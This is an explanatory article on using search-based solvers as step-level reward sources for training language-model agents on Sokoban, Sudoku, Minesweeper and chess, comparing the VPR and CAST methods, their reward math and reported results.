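# Search-based verifiers as reward sources for training language-model agents, and how the strength of the oracle limits what is learned

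## What is a search-based verifier, and what problem does it solve?

A search-based verifier is a program that grades a learner's moves in a game or puzzle by searching ahead through the possible moves. Researchers have begun to train language models with these grades. A typical case is Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A language model playing Sokoban reads a text drawing of the board, writes out some reasoning, names one direction, and then reads the new board. After dozens of such moves it receives a single number, 1 if every box is on a target and 0 if not. A 0 doesn't show which move ruined the attempt. But an ordinary path-search program can solve a small board from almost any position in a fraction of a second, so it could grade every move.

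Two methods do this. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2026) introduces VPR, which rewards a move that the search rates among the best available. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), short for Credit Assignment from Solver Teachers, rewards a move by how much closer it brings the board to a solution. Both papers use the terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

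### Policies, episodes and rewards

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, where the state is the situation the learner faces, such as the current board. When the learner is a language model, the model itself is the policy. It produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a small program called a parser extracts the chosen action from the text. The environment then carries out the action and returns a new state. An episode is one attempt, from the opening position to the end. In Wang and colleagues' version of Sokoban, an episode ends when the model solves the board, pushes a box into a position that makes the puzzle unsolvable, or runs out of turns. An illegal move leaves the board unchanged and uses up a turn.

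An outcome reward arrives once, at the end of the episode. If the episode has $T$ steps, the reward $r_t$ at step $t$ is

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task is solved} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An outcome reward is appealing because it is unambiguous whether the boxes are on the targets. A process reward is given at every step, so it also needs a way to judge unfinished positions, and its usefulness depends on how good those judgements are.

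Training uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than a baseline in the same situation, rather than the raw reward. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gives the standard definitions. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average reward that the policy earns from state $s$ onward, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average reward if the learner first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage is $A = Q - V$. Suppose a model wins 80% of the time from some position, but only 50% of the time after a certain push. The push has an advantage of −0.3, so training should make it rarer even though it still leads to a win half the time. Subtracting $V$ does not bias the update, because any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the update's average direction unchanged and affects only its noise. Yuan and colleagues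 give a short proof of this textbook fact.

The difficulty is to know the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used training method, learns a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a variant that does without the critic and so saves memory. This is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes $G$ separate attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage relative to the others:

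$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. With eight attempts of which two succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65. Since an attempt counts only in comparison with its peers, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than they would use with PPO, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt in proportion to its advantage. A cap, the clip, removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

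### Why a reward at the end fades with length

GRPO with an outcome reward gives the same advantage to every token of every turn in an attempt. Wang and colleagues identify this as the root cause of the difficulty in long games. If a Sokoban attempt makes twenty sound moves and then one fatal push, training penalizes the sound moves along with the push. It also reinforces aimless moves in an attempt that eventually succeeds. These errors average out over very many attempts, because sound moves appear more often in successes than in failures, but the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of the episode.

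A toy model can quantify the growth. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps and the policy gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single parameter $\theta$ determines $p$ through the logistic function, so $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The learning signal is the rate at which the expected reward rises with $\theta$, which is the gradient that training follows.

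With a reward of 1 for each correct step, the expected total is $Tp$, and the slope is

$$T\,p(1-p).$$

With an outcome reward, the learner earns 1 only if all $T$ steps are right, which happens with probability $p^T$. The slope of that is $T p^{T-1} \times p(1-p)$, or

$$T\,p^{T}(1-p).$$

For a policy that is right nine times in ten, the two come out as follows.

| Steps in the episode | Chance of a flawless episode | Signal with step rewards | Signal with an outcome reward |
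|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 0.026 |

The step-reward signal grows in proportion to length, while the outcome signal grows at first and then shrinks toward zero. The ratio of the step-reward signal to the outcome signal is $1/p^{T-1}$, which is about 7 at twenty steps and about 175 at fifty.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets part of this, since it magnifies a rare success. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, credits the normalisation with keeping the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse, because it brings out the differences between answers to the same problem. But if all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At fifty steps in the toy model, about 96% of groups of eight contain no success. Real models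 can have the same problem early in training. Yuan and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model that solved 5.2% of their Sokoban boards before training, and their GRPO baseline made eight attempts at each board. At that success rate, about 65% of groups would contain only failures, and more if some boards are harder than others.

The toy model assumes that a single mistake loses the game, which is true of few games. Minesweeper comes close, since the player uncovers cells on a grid with hidden mines and uncovering a mine ends the game. In Sokoban, a step in the wrong direction usually wastes only the time it takes to walk back, and only certain pushes make the puzzle unsolvable. In games where most mistakes can be undone, the outcome signal weakens more slowly than the formula predicts. The model also assumes that the step rewards are correct, but a verifier has to supply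 those rewards.

### How the search works

Breadth-first search is the simplest method. It starts from the current position and lists every position one move away, then every new position two moves away, and so on, skipping any it has already met. The first solved position it finds is the nearest one, because it has already checked every closer position. The distance to that position is the cost-to-go, the least number of further steps needed to solve the task. A program that can compute it can grade a move by comparing the cost-to-go before and after. In Sokoban, a move that takes the board from nine steps away to eight lies on a shortest solution, while one that takes it from nine to ten wastes two steps, the move itself and the one that makes up for it. If a push makes the board unsolvable, the cost-to-go becomes infinite.

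The number of positions limits breadth-first search. A Sokoban board with 16 free cells and two boxes has at most 1,680 arrangements of boxes and player. With 25 free cells and three boxes, the maximum is 50,600, and each added box multiplies it further. Yuan and colleagues therefore bounded their search. For Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way of a red one, Wang and colleagues searched backward from all the solved positions at once. This fills a table with the distance to a solution from every position that can reach one, so the verifier can then grade by looking up distances in the table.

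A* search (pronounced "A star") reaches the same answer with less work by examining the most promising positions first. It ranks each position $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to get there and $h(n)$ is a quick guess at the number still to go. If the guess never exceeds the true distance, the heuristic is admissible, and the first solution that A* settles on is a shortest one. For Sokoban, Wang and colleagues paired each box with a target so as to make the total distance as small as possible, and used that total as $h$. The guess is admissible because each push moves one box by one cell, so no solution can need fewer moves. Their description has a loose end, though. The main text names weighted A*, a variant that multiplies $h$ by some factor to save time and can lose the guarantee of a shortest path, while the appendix describes plain A* with the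 guarantee intact.

Neither method carries over directly to a game such as chess or Go, where an opponent chooses every second move and the tree of possible continuations is far too large to exhaust. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, samples the tree. Anthony and colleagues describe the version they used for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The program repeats a cycle of four steps:

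1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree, choosing at each point by a formula that weighs past results against neglect.
2. Expansion. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulation. From there it plays the game out to the end, in the plainest version with random moves.
4. Backup. It carries the result back along the path and updates the counts for every move on it.

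The usual selection formula is the "upper confidence bounds for trees" rule:

$$UCT(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried move $a$ there, $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from those tries, and $c$ is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The left-hand term is the average reward from the move. The right-hand term is large for moves with few tries. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 simulations and another has won 5 of 10, with $c = 1$. Their scores are 0.82 and 1.19, so the next simulation goes to the second move, which has a lower average but has been tried less. If that move keeps doing badly, its score drops and the program tries other moves. At the end, the program picks the move with the most visits.

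The simulation budget, $N$, is the number of these cycles the program runs before it judges a move. Anthony and colleagues used 10,000. The budget is the main setting that determines how strong an MCTS oracle is, and a small budget makes its judgments noisy. Increasing the budget can improve play only modestly. In Anthony and colleagues' Hex tests, a search with twice the simulations won 56% of its games against the original.

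### Exact solvers and estimates

A completed shortest-path search establishes a fact about the puzzle, while MCTS produces an estimate by averaging over simulated games. That estimate depends on how many games were simulated and how well the simulated players played. A conventional chess engine also produces an estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Stockfish of the time searched a vast tree of moves and scored the positions at its edge with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as material and king safety. Used as a grader, either MCTS or a conventional engine can mark a good move wrong.

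A single program can also be exact on only some positions. A breadth-first search with a bound, for example, gives no answer when it cannot solve a position within that bound. Even exact calculation does not guarantee a win. The Minesweeper oracle of Yuan and colleagues counts every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and derives the exact probability of a mine in each cell. When no cell is certainly safe, it has to guess, so it picks the least risky one. Playing by itself, it won 78.6% of boards, compared with 100% for the Sokoban and Sudoku oracles.

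Exact verification takes little compute on small puzzles. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 98 milliseconds per Sokoban step for breadth-first search, and under half a millisecond for the Sudoku and Minesweeper oracles. Wang and colleagues estimate that solver queries take up 0.0073% of the time of a Sokoban training step, most of which is spent generating the model's text. These figures come from grids no larger than nine by nine and would not hold for much larger problems.

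### Where the idea comes from

Researchers trained networks on the output of a search before they applied the method to language models. Anthony and colleagues proposed expert iteration in 2017. An "apprentice" network learns to predict the moves that a slow tree search, the "expert", would choose. The search then uses the apprentice to decide which moves to focus on, and the stronger search produces the next round of training data. On a nine-by-nine Hex board, a network trained on 400,000 positions labelled by Monte Carlo tree search played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games without lookahead. When the network guided the search, the guided search won 97% of games against the unguided version. A network trained on the share of simulations that went to each move also beat one trained only on the chosen move by about 50 points on the Elo scale used in competitive chess,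 although the two predicted the search's choice about equally well. The shares show which moves are nearly tied, so the network loses little by confusing two moves of similar strength.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero ran the same kind of loop at far greater scale and reached superhuman Go without learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network to match the move probabilities that MCTS produced and to predict the game's final result. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes the training data as triples of a position, the search's move probabilities and the search's estimate of the position's value. In these systems, the network learns from the search's results, and the search improves as the network does.

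Training a language model with an outside solver lacks that loop. The Sokoban solver in VPR or CAST doesn't use the model, so it doesn't get stronger during training. AlphaZero's network also started with random parameters and output a probability for each legal move, which training could compare directly with the search's probabilities. A language model starts with broad abilities and outputs text. Wang and colleagues point out that distilling one language model into another usually requires the teacher's probabilities over all tokens, whereas a solver returns only a move or a distance. The solver can score the action that the parser extracts, but not the reasoning that precedes it.

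The solver could instead play thousands of perfect games for the model to copy. Wang and colleagues object that such games include only the positions that a perfect player reaches, and give the model little help once it has made a mistake. Grading the model's own moves gives it feedback in the positions where it makes mistakes. DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, did something similar by asking an expert for the right move in states that the learner had visited. The argument remains mostly untested for language models. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with direct imitation of the oracle, and the trained baselines in Wang and colleagues' main results do not include a model that copies the solver.

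## How is a solver's output turned into a reward?

A solver returns moves or distances, but a training algorithm needs a number for each action. VPR and CAST compute that number by different rules, which treat good moves the same way but bad moves differently. The two methods also differ in which positions the model sees during training.

### VPR: is the move in the oracle action set?

The oracle action set, written $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$, holds the actions that the oracle rates as equally best in state $s$. Yuan and colleagues reward an action $a$ as follows:

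$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is legal but not in the set} \\ -1 & \text{if } a \text{ is illegal.} \end{cases}$$

Each game needs its own way of building the set.

In Sokoban, breadth-first search finds the cost-to-go, the fewest moves needed to solve the puzzle from a given position. Every move that begins a shortest solution earns +1, and there is often more than one. For example, if the player has to reach a cell diagonally above, the route that starts by going up may be as short as the route that starts by going sideways.

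In Sudoku, the solver has the finished grid, but a correct digit is rewarded only in certain cells. These are the forced cells, where the row, column and block leave only one possible digit, or, if no cell is forced, the most constrained cells, which have the fewest possible digits left. A correct digit in any other cell earns 0, so the reward favours the order in which a careful player would make deductions over lucky guesses. A wrong digit earns −1 even if it breaks no visible rule, because it can make the rest of the puzzle unsolvable.

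In Minesweeper, the set contains every reveal of a cell with the lowest probability of a mine. The oracle calculates each probability by counting the arrangements of mines that fit the visible numbers. If eight arrangements fit and two of them put a mine in a given cell, the probability for that cell is 25%. A reveal in the set earns +1 even if the cell turns out to hold a mine and the game ends, so VPR grades the decision on the information the player had. The first version of the paper also accepted flags on cells that were certain to hold a mine.

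That first version used a simpler reward, 1 for an accepted action and 0 for anything else, and in Sudoku it accepted every digit that matched the solution. Its search-based game was Tic-Tac-Toe, with Monte Carlo tree search as the oracle. The set there was

$$\mathcal{A}^*(s) = \arg\max_a \, Q_{\text{MCTS}}(s,a),$$

the action with the highest value estimate after, by default, 10,000 simulations. The formula allows for ties, but estimates from simulated games rarely tie exactly. Every opening move in Tic-Tac-Toe leads to a draw under perfect play, so an exact solver would accept all nine. A search that returns slightly different averages for them would accept one and give the other eight a 0. Shortest-path search does not have this problem, because two distances of eleven steps are equal.

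A yes-or-no rule also omits how bad a wrong move is. As written, the rule gives 0 to a Sokoban push that makes the board unsolvable, because the push is legal, and also gives 0 to a harmless step in the wrong direction. The model learns to prefer the oracle's move to both, but the reward does not indicate that the push is worse than the step.

### VPR's state groups

Training turns a reward into an advantage by comparing it with a baseline. In the first version of VPR, each update used 128 attempts that began from different boards. Training standardized the reward for each move against the average for the same turn across all attempts. The third move might be obvious on one board and hard on another, so the comparison mixed the quality of the move with the difficulty of the position. If 60% of all third moves are correct, a correct one has an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. On a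 hard board where the model is right only one time in ten, training then lowers the probability of almost every move it tries. The update is still right on average, for the reason given earlier about baselines, but it is noisier than it needs to be.

The revised method compares moves from the same position. It calls the unit of comparison a state group and proceeds like this at each turn:

1. The model writes four separate responses to the current board, and the parser extracts a candidate action from each.
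2. The oracle grades all four candidates.
3. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which gives the advantage $A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} r_j$.
4. If all four rewards are equal, training leaves the group out of the update.
5. The environment carries out one of the candidates with the highest reward, chosen at random among them, and the next turn begins from the resulting board.

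With one oracle move and three other legal moves in the group, the average reward is 0.25, so the oracle move has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. All four responses contribute to learning, although only one affects the board.

The discount factor, $\gamma$, sets how much later rewards count toward an earlier action. VPR uses $\gamma = 0$, so a move's credit depends only on its own grade. Yuan and colleagues argue that this grade still accounts for later moves, because the oracle searches ahead before assigning it. For example, a Sokoban move earns +1 only if it lies on a complete path to a solution.

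Step 5 changes which boards the model sees. Let $p$ be the probability that a single response contains an oracle move. The executed move is an oracle move unless all four candidates miss, which gives a probability of

$$1 - (1-p)^4.$$

For $p = 0.3$ this is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. If responses are also assumed independent here and every candidate is legal, the share of groups in which all four rewards are equal is $p^4 + (1-p)^4$.

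| Chance that one response has an oracle move | Chance that the executed move is one | Groups with nothing to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 66% |
| 30% | 76% | 25% |
| 60% | 97% | 16% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

The right-hand column shows that the model learns most from positions where it is sometimes right. As it masters a type of position, groups from those positions stop contributing, and the remaining signal comes from positions it still sometimes gets wrong. The signal also disappears where the model almost always fails, so VPR partly shares GRPO's problem with groups of failures. In VPR, however, the problem arises on single moves, where a success is far more likely than over a whole game.

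The middle column also means that training takes place on better boards than the policy would reach by itself, a shift that Yuan and colleagues also discuss. A policy that finds an oracle move 60% of the time would stay on a shortest solution for ten moves in about 0.6% of attempts if it played alone. If the best of four candidates is executed each time, the figure is about 77%. This helps early in training, because a weak model gets to practise positions near the end of a puzzle that it would otherwise almost never see. When the model plays without the oracle, however, it has to continue from its own mistakes. It has learned that those moves were bad, since the rejected candidates also count in the update, but it has had much less practice at recovering from them. Covering such positions was supposed to be an advantage of grading a learner's own moves over copying expert games, and the selection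 step gives up part of that advantage.

### CAST: how much closer did the move bring the board?

Wang and colleagues start from the cost-to-go, written $N(s)$. They treat the game as a shortest-path problem in which each action costs 1, so the value of a state to a perfect player is $V(s) = -N(s)$. Taking action $a$ costs one step and leads to a new state $s'$. The advantage of the action under the solver is then

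$$A(s,a) = \underbrace{-1 - N(s')}_{Q(s,a)} - \underbrace{(-N(s))}_{V(s)} = N(s) - N(s') - 1.$$

A perfect move lowers the cost-to-go by exactly one, so its advantage is 0, and every other move has a negative advantage. Wang and colleagues add 1 to make progress positive:

$$\tilde{A}(s,a) = N(s) - N(s').$$

The reward for a move is the drop in cost-to-go. A good move lowers it by one and scores +1, a move that leaves it unchanged scores 0, and a move that raises it scores below zero.

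A move that makes the puzzle unsolvable raises the cost-to-go to infinity, and no training algorithm can use a score of minus infinity. CAST caps the penalty at $-N(s)$, where $N(s)$ is the number of steps that would have won the game from the position before the move. As a result, a fatal push made twelve steps from a solution scores −12, while one made two steps from a solution scores only −2. The second push probably reduces the chance of winning by more, because a model is usually more likely to win from the nearer position and both pushes lose the game.

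The raw scores still have a few very large negative values among many of size one. CAST compresses them with the inverse hyperbolic sine:

$$g(x) = \operatorname{asinh}(x) = \ln\!\left(x + \sqrt{x^2+1}\right).$$

The function is almost a straight line near zero, so small scores keep their spacing. It grows like a logarithm for large values, but unlike a logarithm, it also accepts zero and negative numbers and keeps their sign.

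Take a Sokoban board with a cost-to-go of 12. The table compares four possible moves under both methods.

| Move | Cost-to-go afterwards | VPR reward | CAST score | CAST after asinh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step on a shortest solution | 11 | +1 | +1 | 0.88 |
| Idle move (illegal, board unchanged) | 12 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step in the wrong direction | 13 | 0 | −1 | −0.88 |
| Push that makes the board unsolvable | infinite | 0 | −12 | −3.18 |

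The methods agree only on the first row. VPR gives its lowest reward only to illegal actions, which just waste a turn in Wang and colleagues' environment, while CAST gives its lowest score only to the push that loses the game. CAST's ordering seems more sensible for learning to play Sokoban. However, VPR's −1 is useful for teaching a small language model to produce legal moves, which it must do before search can help it.

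The next step rescales the scores. CAST divides each compressed score by the root mean square of all compressed scores in the batch, a measure of their typical size:

$$h(\tilde{A}) = \frac{g(\tilde{A})}{\text{RMS}(g) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This puts games with long and short solutions on the same scale. It does not subtract the average, as GRPO does, because Wang and colleagues want zero to go on meaning "no progress". In a batch of mostly good moves, subtracting the average would turn a merely adequate move negative.

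A hypothetical batch of ten moves shows why the asinh compression comes before the rescaling. Six moves are good, two are idle, one goes in the wrong direction and one is a fatal push from twelve steps away. With asinh, the root mean square is 1.25, so each good move gets 0.71 and the fatal push gets −2.55. Without asinh, the root mean square would be 3.89, so each good move would get 0.26 and the fatal push −3.09, outweighing all six good moves. When Wang and colleagues tested removing each operation on Sokoban, removing asinh did the most damage, and removing the rescaling made the later part of training less stable.

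CAST then adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage of the attempt:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, h(\tilde{A}_{i,t}).$$

Here $i$ is the attempt, $t$ is the turn, and $\alpha$ is a weight that Wang and colleagues set to 0.1 after trying other values. Every token in the turn receives this combined advantage.

Because its weight is so small, the solver's score only adjusts the outcome signal in most attempts. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, each failure had an outcome advantage of −0.58. Adding the scores from the ten-move batch gives a good move in a failed attempt a total of −0.51 and a fatal push −0.83. Training still makes the good move less likely, just not by as much. The solver has its clearest effect when all eight attempts fail. The outcome advantage is then zero everywhere, and the sign of the solver's score decides whether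 a move becomes more or less likely. Wang and colleagues built CAST on DAPO, a variant of GRPO with an option to discard such groups, but left the option off so that the model could still learn from the solver's scores.

CAST also differs from VPR in how it collects attempts. It makes eight complete attempts at each board and carries out whatever move the model chooses, so the model trains on boards it reaches on its own, including those that follow its mistakes.

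### When distance depends on luck

In Sokoban and Rush Hour, the visible board determines the cost-to-go. Rush Hour also requires a choice of how to count moves, and CAST counts a slide of any length as one move. Minesweeper has no such cost-to-go, because the number of reveals a player needs depends on mines the player cannot see.

Wang and colleagues replace $N(s)$ with the number of reveals their own solver needs to clear every safe cell. The solver does not look at the mines, but it plays on the real board, so its guesses can hit them. If one does, the count is infinite. The score therefore depends on luck as well as skill. If no cell is certainly safe and the model reveals the least risky one, it receives the fatal penalty when that cell holds a mine, whereas VPR would give the same decision +1. A safe reveal can also receive CAST's full penalty if it leads to a board on which the solver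 would guess wrong. The cap has no finite value to use when the solver would have lost from the board before the move.

Each Minesweeper board starts with a safe area already open, and Wang and colleagues expect only a few boards to require a guess. Over many boards, good and bad luck should partly cancel out. But a Minesweeper score is still a noisier measure of a move's quality than a Sokoban score, even though both come from deterministic programs.

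The two methods also reward flags differently. A flag marks a suspected mine but reveals nothing, so under CAST it should leave the count of reveals unchanged and earn 0. The first version of VPR gave a correct flag the same reward as a safe reveal.

### Engine scores

A chess engine scores every legal move, though it doesn't supply an exact set of best moves or a distance to victory. The traditional unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Engines can also report the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, written $p_W$, $p_D$ and $p_L$, which lie conveniently between 0 and 1. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models learning chess, compared three rewards based on Stockfish's probabilities. The expected score, $p_W + \frac{1}{2}p_D$, counts a draw as half a win. The win rate, $p_W$, gives a move that saves a draw from a lost position no more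 credit than one that loses. The third reward uses only a move's rank among the legal moves, from 1 for the best down to 0 for the worst. With 30 legal moves, the second-best gets a reward of 0.97 even if it gives away the queen. The expected score produced the best learning curve on chess puzzles, which is consistent with its keeping the most information about how much worse one move is than another. None of these rewards measures progress from the previous position, but that isn't necessary here because GRPO compares several answers to the same position, so the position's general strength cancels out.

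### Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a Sokoban player earned +1 for every step toward a solution and nothing for a step away, and training added up the rewards over the whole attempt. From twelve steps away, solving the board directly would earn 12. With a limit of 30 turns, the player could instead take nine steps backward and 21 forward and earn 21. VPR's reward has this form, but it avoids the problem because $\gamma = 0$, so each move is judged only by its own reward, and a backward step never earns more than a forward one.

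Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to a missing mathematical form. The safe form starts from a potential, which is any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding such a reward, known as potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every task, so any other form must rely on specific properties of the task.

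The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. Over an attempt that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A player who walks in a circle gains nothing. If the potential has the same value wherever an attempt can end, the total is the same for every policy, so it cannot make one policy look better than another.

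With $\Phi(s) = -N(s)$ and $\gamma = 1$, the shaping formula gives CAST's raw score, $N(s) - N(s')$, which is the drop in cost-to-go. From twelve steps away, every route to a solution earns a total of +12, whether it takes twelve moves or twenty. But the guarantee assumes that training adds up rewards over the rest of the attempt, and CAST credits each drop only to its own turn. If the rewards were summed, a step in the wrong direction would lose 1 and gain it back later, so it would score no worse than a direct step. Because CAST counts only the loss against that step, its score distinguishes the two moves, but the guarantee does not apply.

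Wang and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem for a narrower claim, that two rewards derived from the solver are equivalent when training adds up future rewards. One is the solver's advantage for a move. The other equals −1 for every move in their deterministic games, so fewer moves mean a smaller total penalty. If each turn received only its own reward, only the advantage would indicate which move to choose, because the other reward is the same for every move. CAST gives each turn only its own score, so the equivalence does not extend the guarantee to CAST.

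The asinh compression also breaks the form. Suppose a push in the wrong direction raises the cost-to-go from 12 to 15, and three good moves bring it back to 12. The raw scores are −3, +1, +1 and +1, which sum to zero. After asinh they are −1.82 and three times 0.88, a net gain of 0.83 even though the board is no closer to a solution. The capped penalty also departs from the form, because it depends on the board before the fatal push and so does not correspond to a fixed potential for the lost board. CAST does not add its scores across turns, so the model cannot collect the 0.83 gain by repeating the cycle. But without the cancellation, the theorem gives no guarantee about the resulting policy.

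Yuan and colleagues claim no such guarantee for VPR. They describe its average update, when the reward is two-valued and the oracle is exact, as a kind of filtered imitation, in which the model tries moves and learns to imitate the ones the oracle accepts. The aim is for the model to choose those moves more often in the positions reached during training, which is different from solving more boards.

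In Sokoban, a policy that always chooses an oracle move shortens the distance to a solution by one each time, so it solves every solvable board in the fewest possible steps. In Minesweeper, even a policy that always follows the oracle may not win as often as possible, because the least risky reveal does not always give the best chance of clearing the board. In either game, an imperfect policy may face a conflict between following the oracle and winning. A shortest Sokoban solution might require pushing a box along a wall, where one wrong push makes the board unsolvable, while a route four steps longer keeps the box away from walls. If the turn limit allows both, a model that makes occasional mistakes would win more often by the longer route. VPR gives the first step of that route 0, and CAST gives it a negative score. CAST's outcome term can still favour the longer route if it wins more often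 in practice, but VPR has no term that could do this.

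## Do agents trained this way play better, and does the gain carry over to other tasks?

VPR and CAST both reward something other than winning, so each method should be judged by how often the trained model wins without the oracle. In every game in the CAST paper and the revised VPR paper, the model trained with solver rewards won more often than models trained on outcomes alone, by about 4 to 52 percentage points. The gains on unrelated tasks are mostly smaller, and it is harder to tell how much of them comes from the solver.

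### Two versions of VPR

The two versions of the VPR paper report different experiments. The first, from May 2026, covers Qwen3-4B trained on Tic-Tac-Toe, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The model trained with VPR solved 56.3% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 48.4% for the model trained with an outcome reward.

Yuan and colleagues described their evaluation in that version as three runs of 100 games, but some of the published percentages cannot come from 300 games. One is 3.91%, but eleven wins in 300 games would be 3.67% and twelve would be 4.00%. Five wins in 128 games would be 3.91%, and the Sudoku results also fit 128 games, as 72 and 62 wins. The paper does not confirm that the evaluation used 128 games, though each training update used 128 attempts. If 128 is right, the Sudoku result is a difference of ten wins, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in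 five.

The revised version, current as of October 2026, replaced Tic-Tac-Toe with Sokoban and introduced the state groups and the three-valued reward. It tested every method's trained models on the same five sets of 100 games. The table gives the percentage of games won, with the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Game | Before training | GRPO | VPR | The oracle itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
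| Sokoban (7×7, three boxes) | 5.2 ± 3.4 | 12.2 ± 1.1 | 28.4 ± 2.8 | 100 |
| Sudoku (9×9, 40 blanks) | 0.0 | 29.0 ± 3.5 | 80.6 ± 4.2 | 100 |
| Minesweeper (5×5, five mines) | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 | 32.6 ± 5.0 | 78.6 ± 3.8 |

VPR also beat VinePPO, a method that estimates the value of a position by letting the model play on from it.

The lead over GRPO on Sudoku grew from 8 points in the first version to 52 in the revised one. Part of the increase came from the GRPO model's score falling from 48.4% to 29.0%, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The new Sudoku reward, which favours digits the player can deduce, may also have helped, but no experiment isolates its effect.

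In Sudoku and Minesweeper, a modest improvement per move can greatly increase the share of games won. If each of the 40 digits in a Sudoku were equally likely to be wrong, a 29% win rate would correspond to errors on 3% of digits, and an 81% win rate to errors on about 0.5%. In Minesweeper, the GRPO model uncovered 73% of the safe cells on average but cleared only 4% of boards. VPR raised these figures to 86% of safe cells and 33% of boards.

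Even with a perfect grader, the Sokoban model failed on seven boards in ten. It received only 100 updates, so longer training might have improved it.

### How far to trust the VPR margins

The differences in the table are several times larger than the stated spreads, so luck in the choice of test boards cannot explain them. But the spreads come from testing one trained model repeatedly. They do not measure how much the result would change if Yuan and colleagues retrained the model with a different random seed, which can matter a good deal in reinforcement learning.

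The amount of computation also differs between the methods. Each VPR update starts from 64 boards and samples four responses at every position, while each GRPO update starts from 32 boards and makes eight complete attempts at each. Both generate 256 responses at the first move, but the number after that depends on how long the games last. A GRPO attempt at Minesweeper ends when the model hits a mine, whereas VPR carries out the best of four candidate moves, so its games probably last longer and provide more training data per update. In Sokoban, good moves end the game sooner, which could have the opposite effect. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the total. They also gave VPR 200 updates on Minesweeper, twice as many as on the other games, and do not state how many the GRPO baseline received.

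A simpler VPR, without the state groups and the selection of the best candidate, helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the sampling scheme. It won 22.6% of Sokoban games, with a spread of 4.8 points. This win rate is 10 points above GRPO's, so most of the gain seems to come from grading moves. The full method adds another 6 points, only slightly more than the spread.

### CAST's results

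Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on repeatability, because they trained each model three times and averaged the results. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same small model, and trained a separate agent for each game. They tested each agent on 200 new boards at the training difficulty and 200 at a harder level not seen in training, with four attempts per board. The harder boards had more boxes, mines or vehicles, and in Sokoban and Minesweeper they were also larger.

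The cleanest comparison is with DAPO, the GRPO variant that CAST builds on, because CAST adds only the solver's score. Averaged over the three games, CAST won 62.1% of the time at the training level and DAPO won 44.7%. At the harder level, CAST won 28.4% and DAPO won 18.7%.

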